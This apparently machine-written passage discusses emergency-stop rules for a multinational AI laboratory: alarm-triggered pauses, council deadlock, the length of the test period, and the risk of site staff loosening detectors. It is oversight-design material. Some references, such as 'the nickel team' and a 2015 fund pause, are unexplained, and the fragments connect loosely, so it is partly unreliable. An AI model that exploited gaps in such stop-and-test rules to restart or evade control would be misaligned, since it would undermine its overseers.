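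The mechanical rule works poorly when the fault is real. If the same fault sets off the alarm again after each six hours of running, the system keeps stopping and restarting, like a fund that kept pausing in August 2015. It runs for three six-hour periods, 18 hours in all, before the repair is finished. If the alarm misses the fault the second time, the faulty system runs for nine days. Market designers can accept an automatic restart because trading usually corrects a wrong price.

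Deadlock is the case that justifies the combined rule's complexity. If two members want a longer stop, two don't, and one abstains, the system keeps running under the discretionary rule because a stop needs three votes. Section 12(k) has a similar default, because a market-wide suspension cannot take effect if the President says nothing. The combined rule reverses that default, so without a decision the laboratory stays shut until the tests have passed.

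This arrangement relies heavily on the tests. If they don't cover the fault, the system will pass them and restart after 72 hours, because a deadlocked council cannot prevent it. One remedy is to let any two members extend the stop once, by a week. A state that wants the laboratory closed might also insist on tests that no system could pass. The council should therefore agree on the tests before any stop and not change them during one, except to add a test for the fault that caused the stop.

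The length of the automatic stop also depends on how long the tests take. At 50 trials an hour, 60 hours allow 3,000 trials, enough for reasonable confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. A standard of once in 10,000 would need 600 hours, or 25 days. A 72-hour stop therefore leaves time for a first screening, a check of the records and a council meeting, but not for enough testing to give strong assurance. A cautious laboratory would restart on a small scale and keep testing as it expanded, as OpenAI did when it ran smaller experiments before its largest one in August.

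The host states could also weaken the rule without a vote. Each alarm costs $6 million, and a site manager who has had three false alarms will want a less sensitive detector. If the council requires a second site to approve any change to a detector, the night shift at one site cannot loosen a safeguard on its own, as the nickel team did. The council should also hold unannounced drills and record how long the slowest site takes to stop, because the system is still running until every site has stopped.
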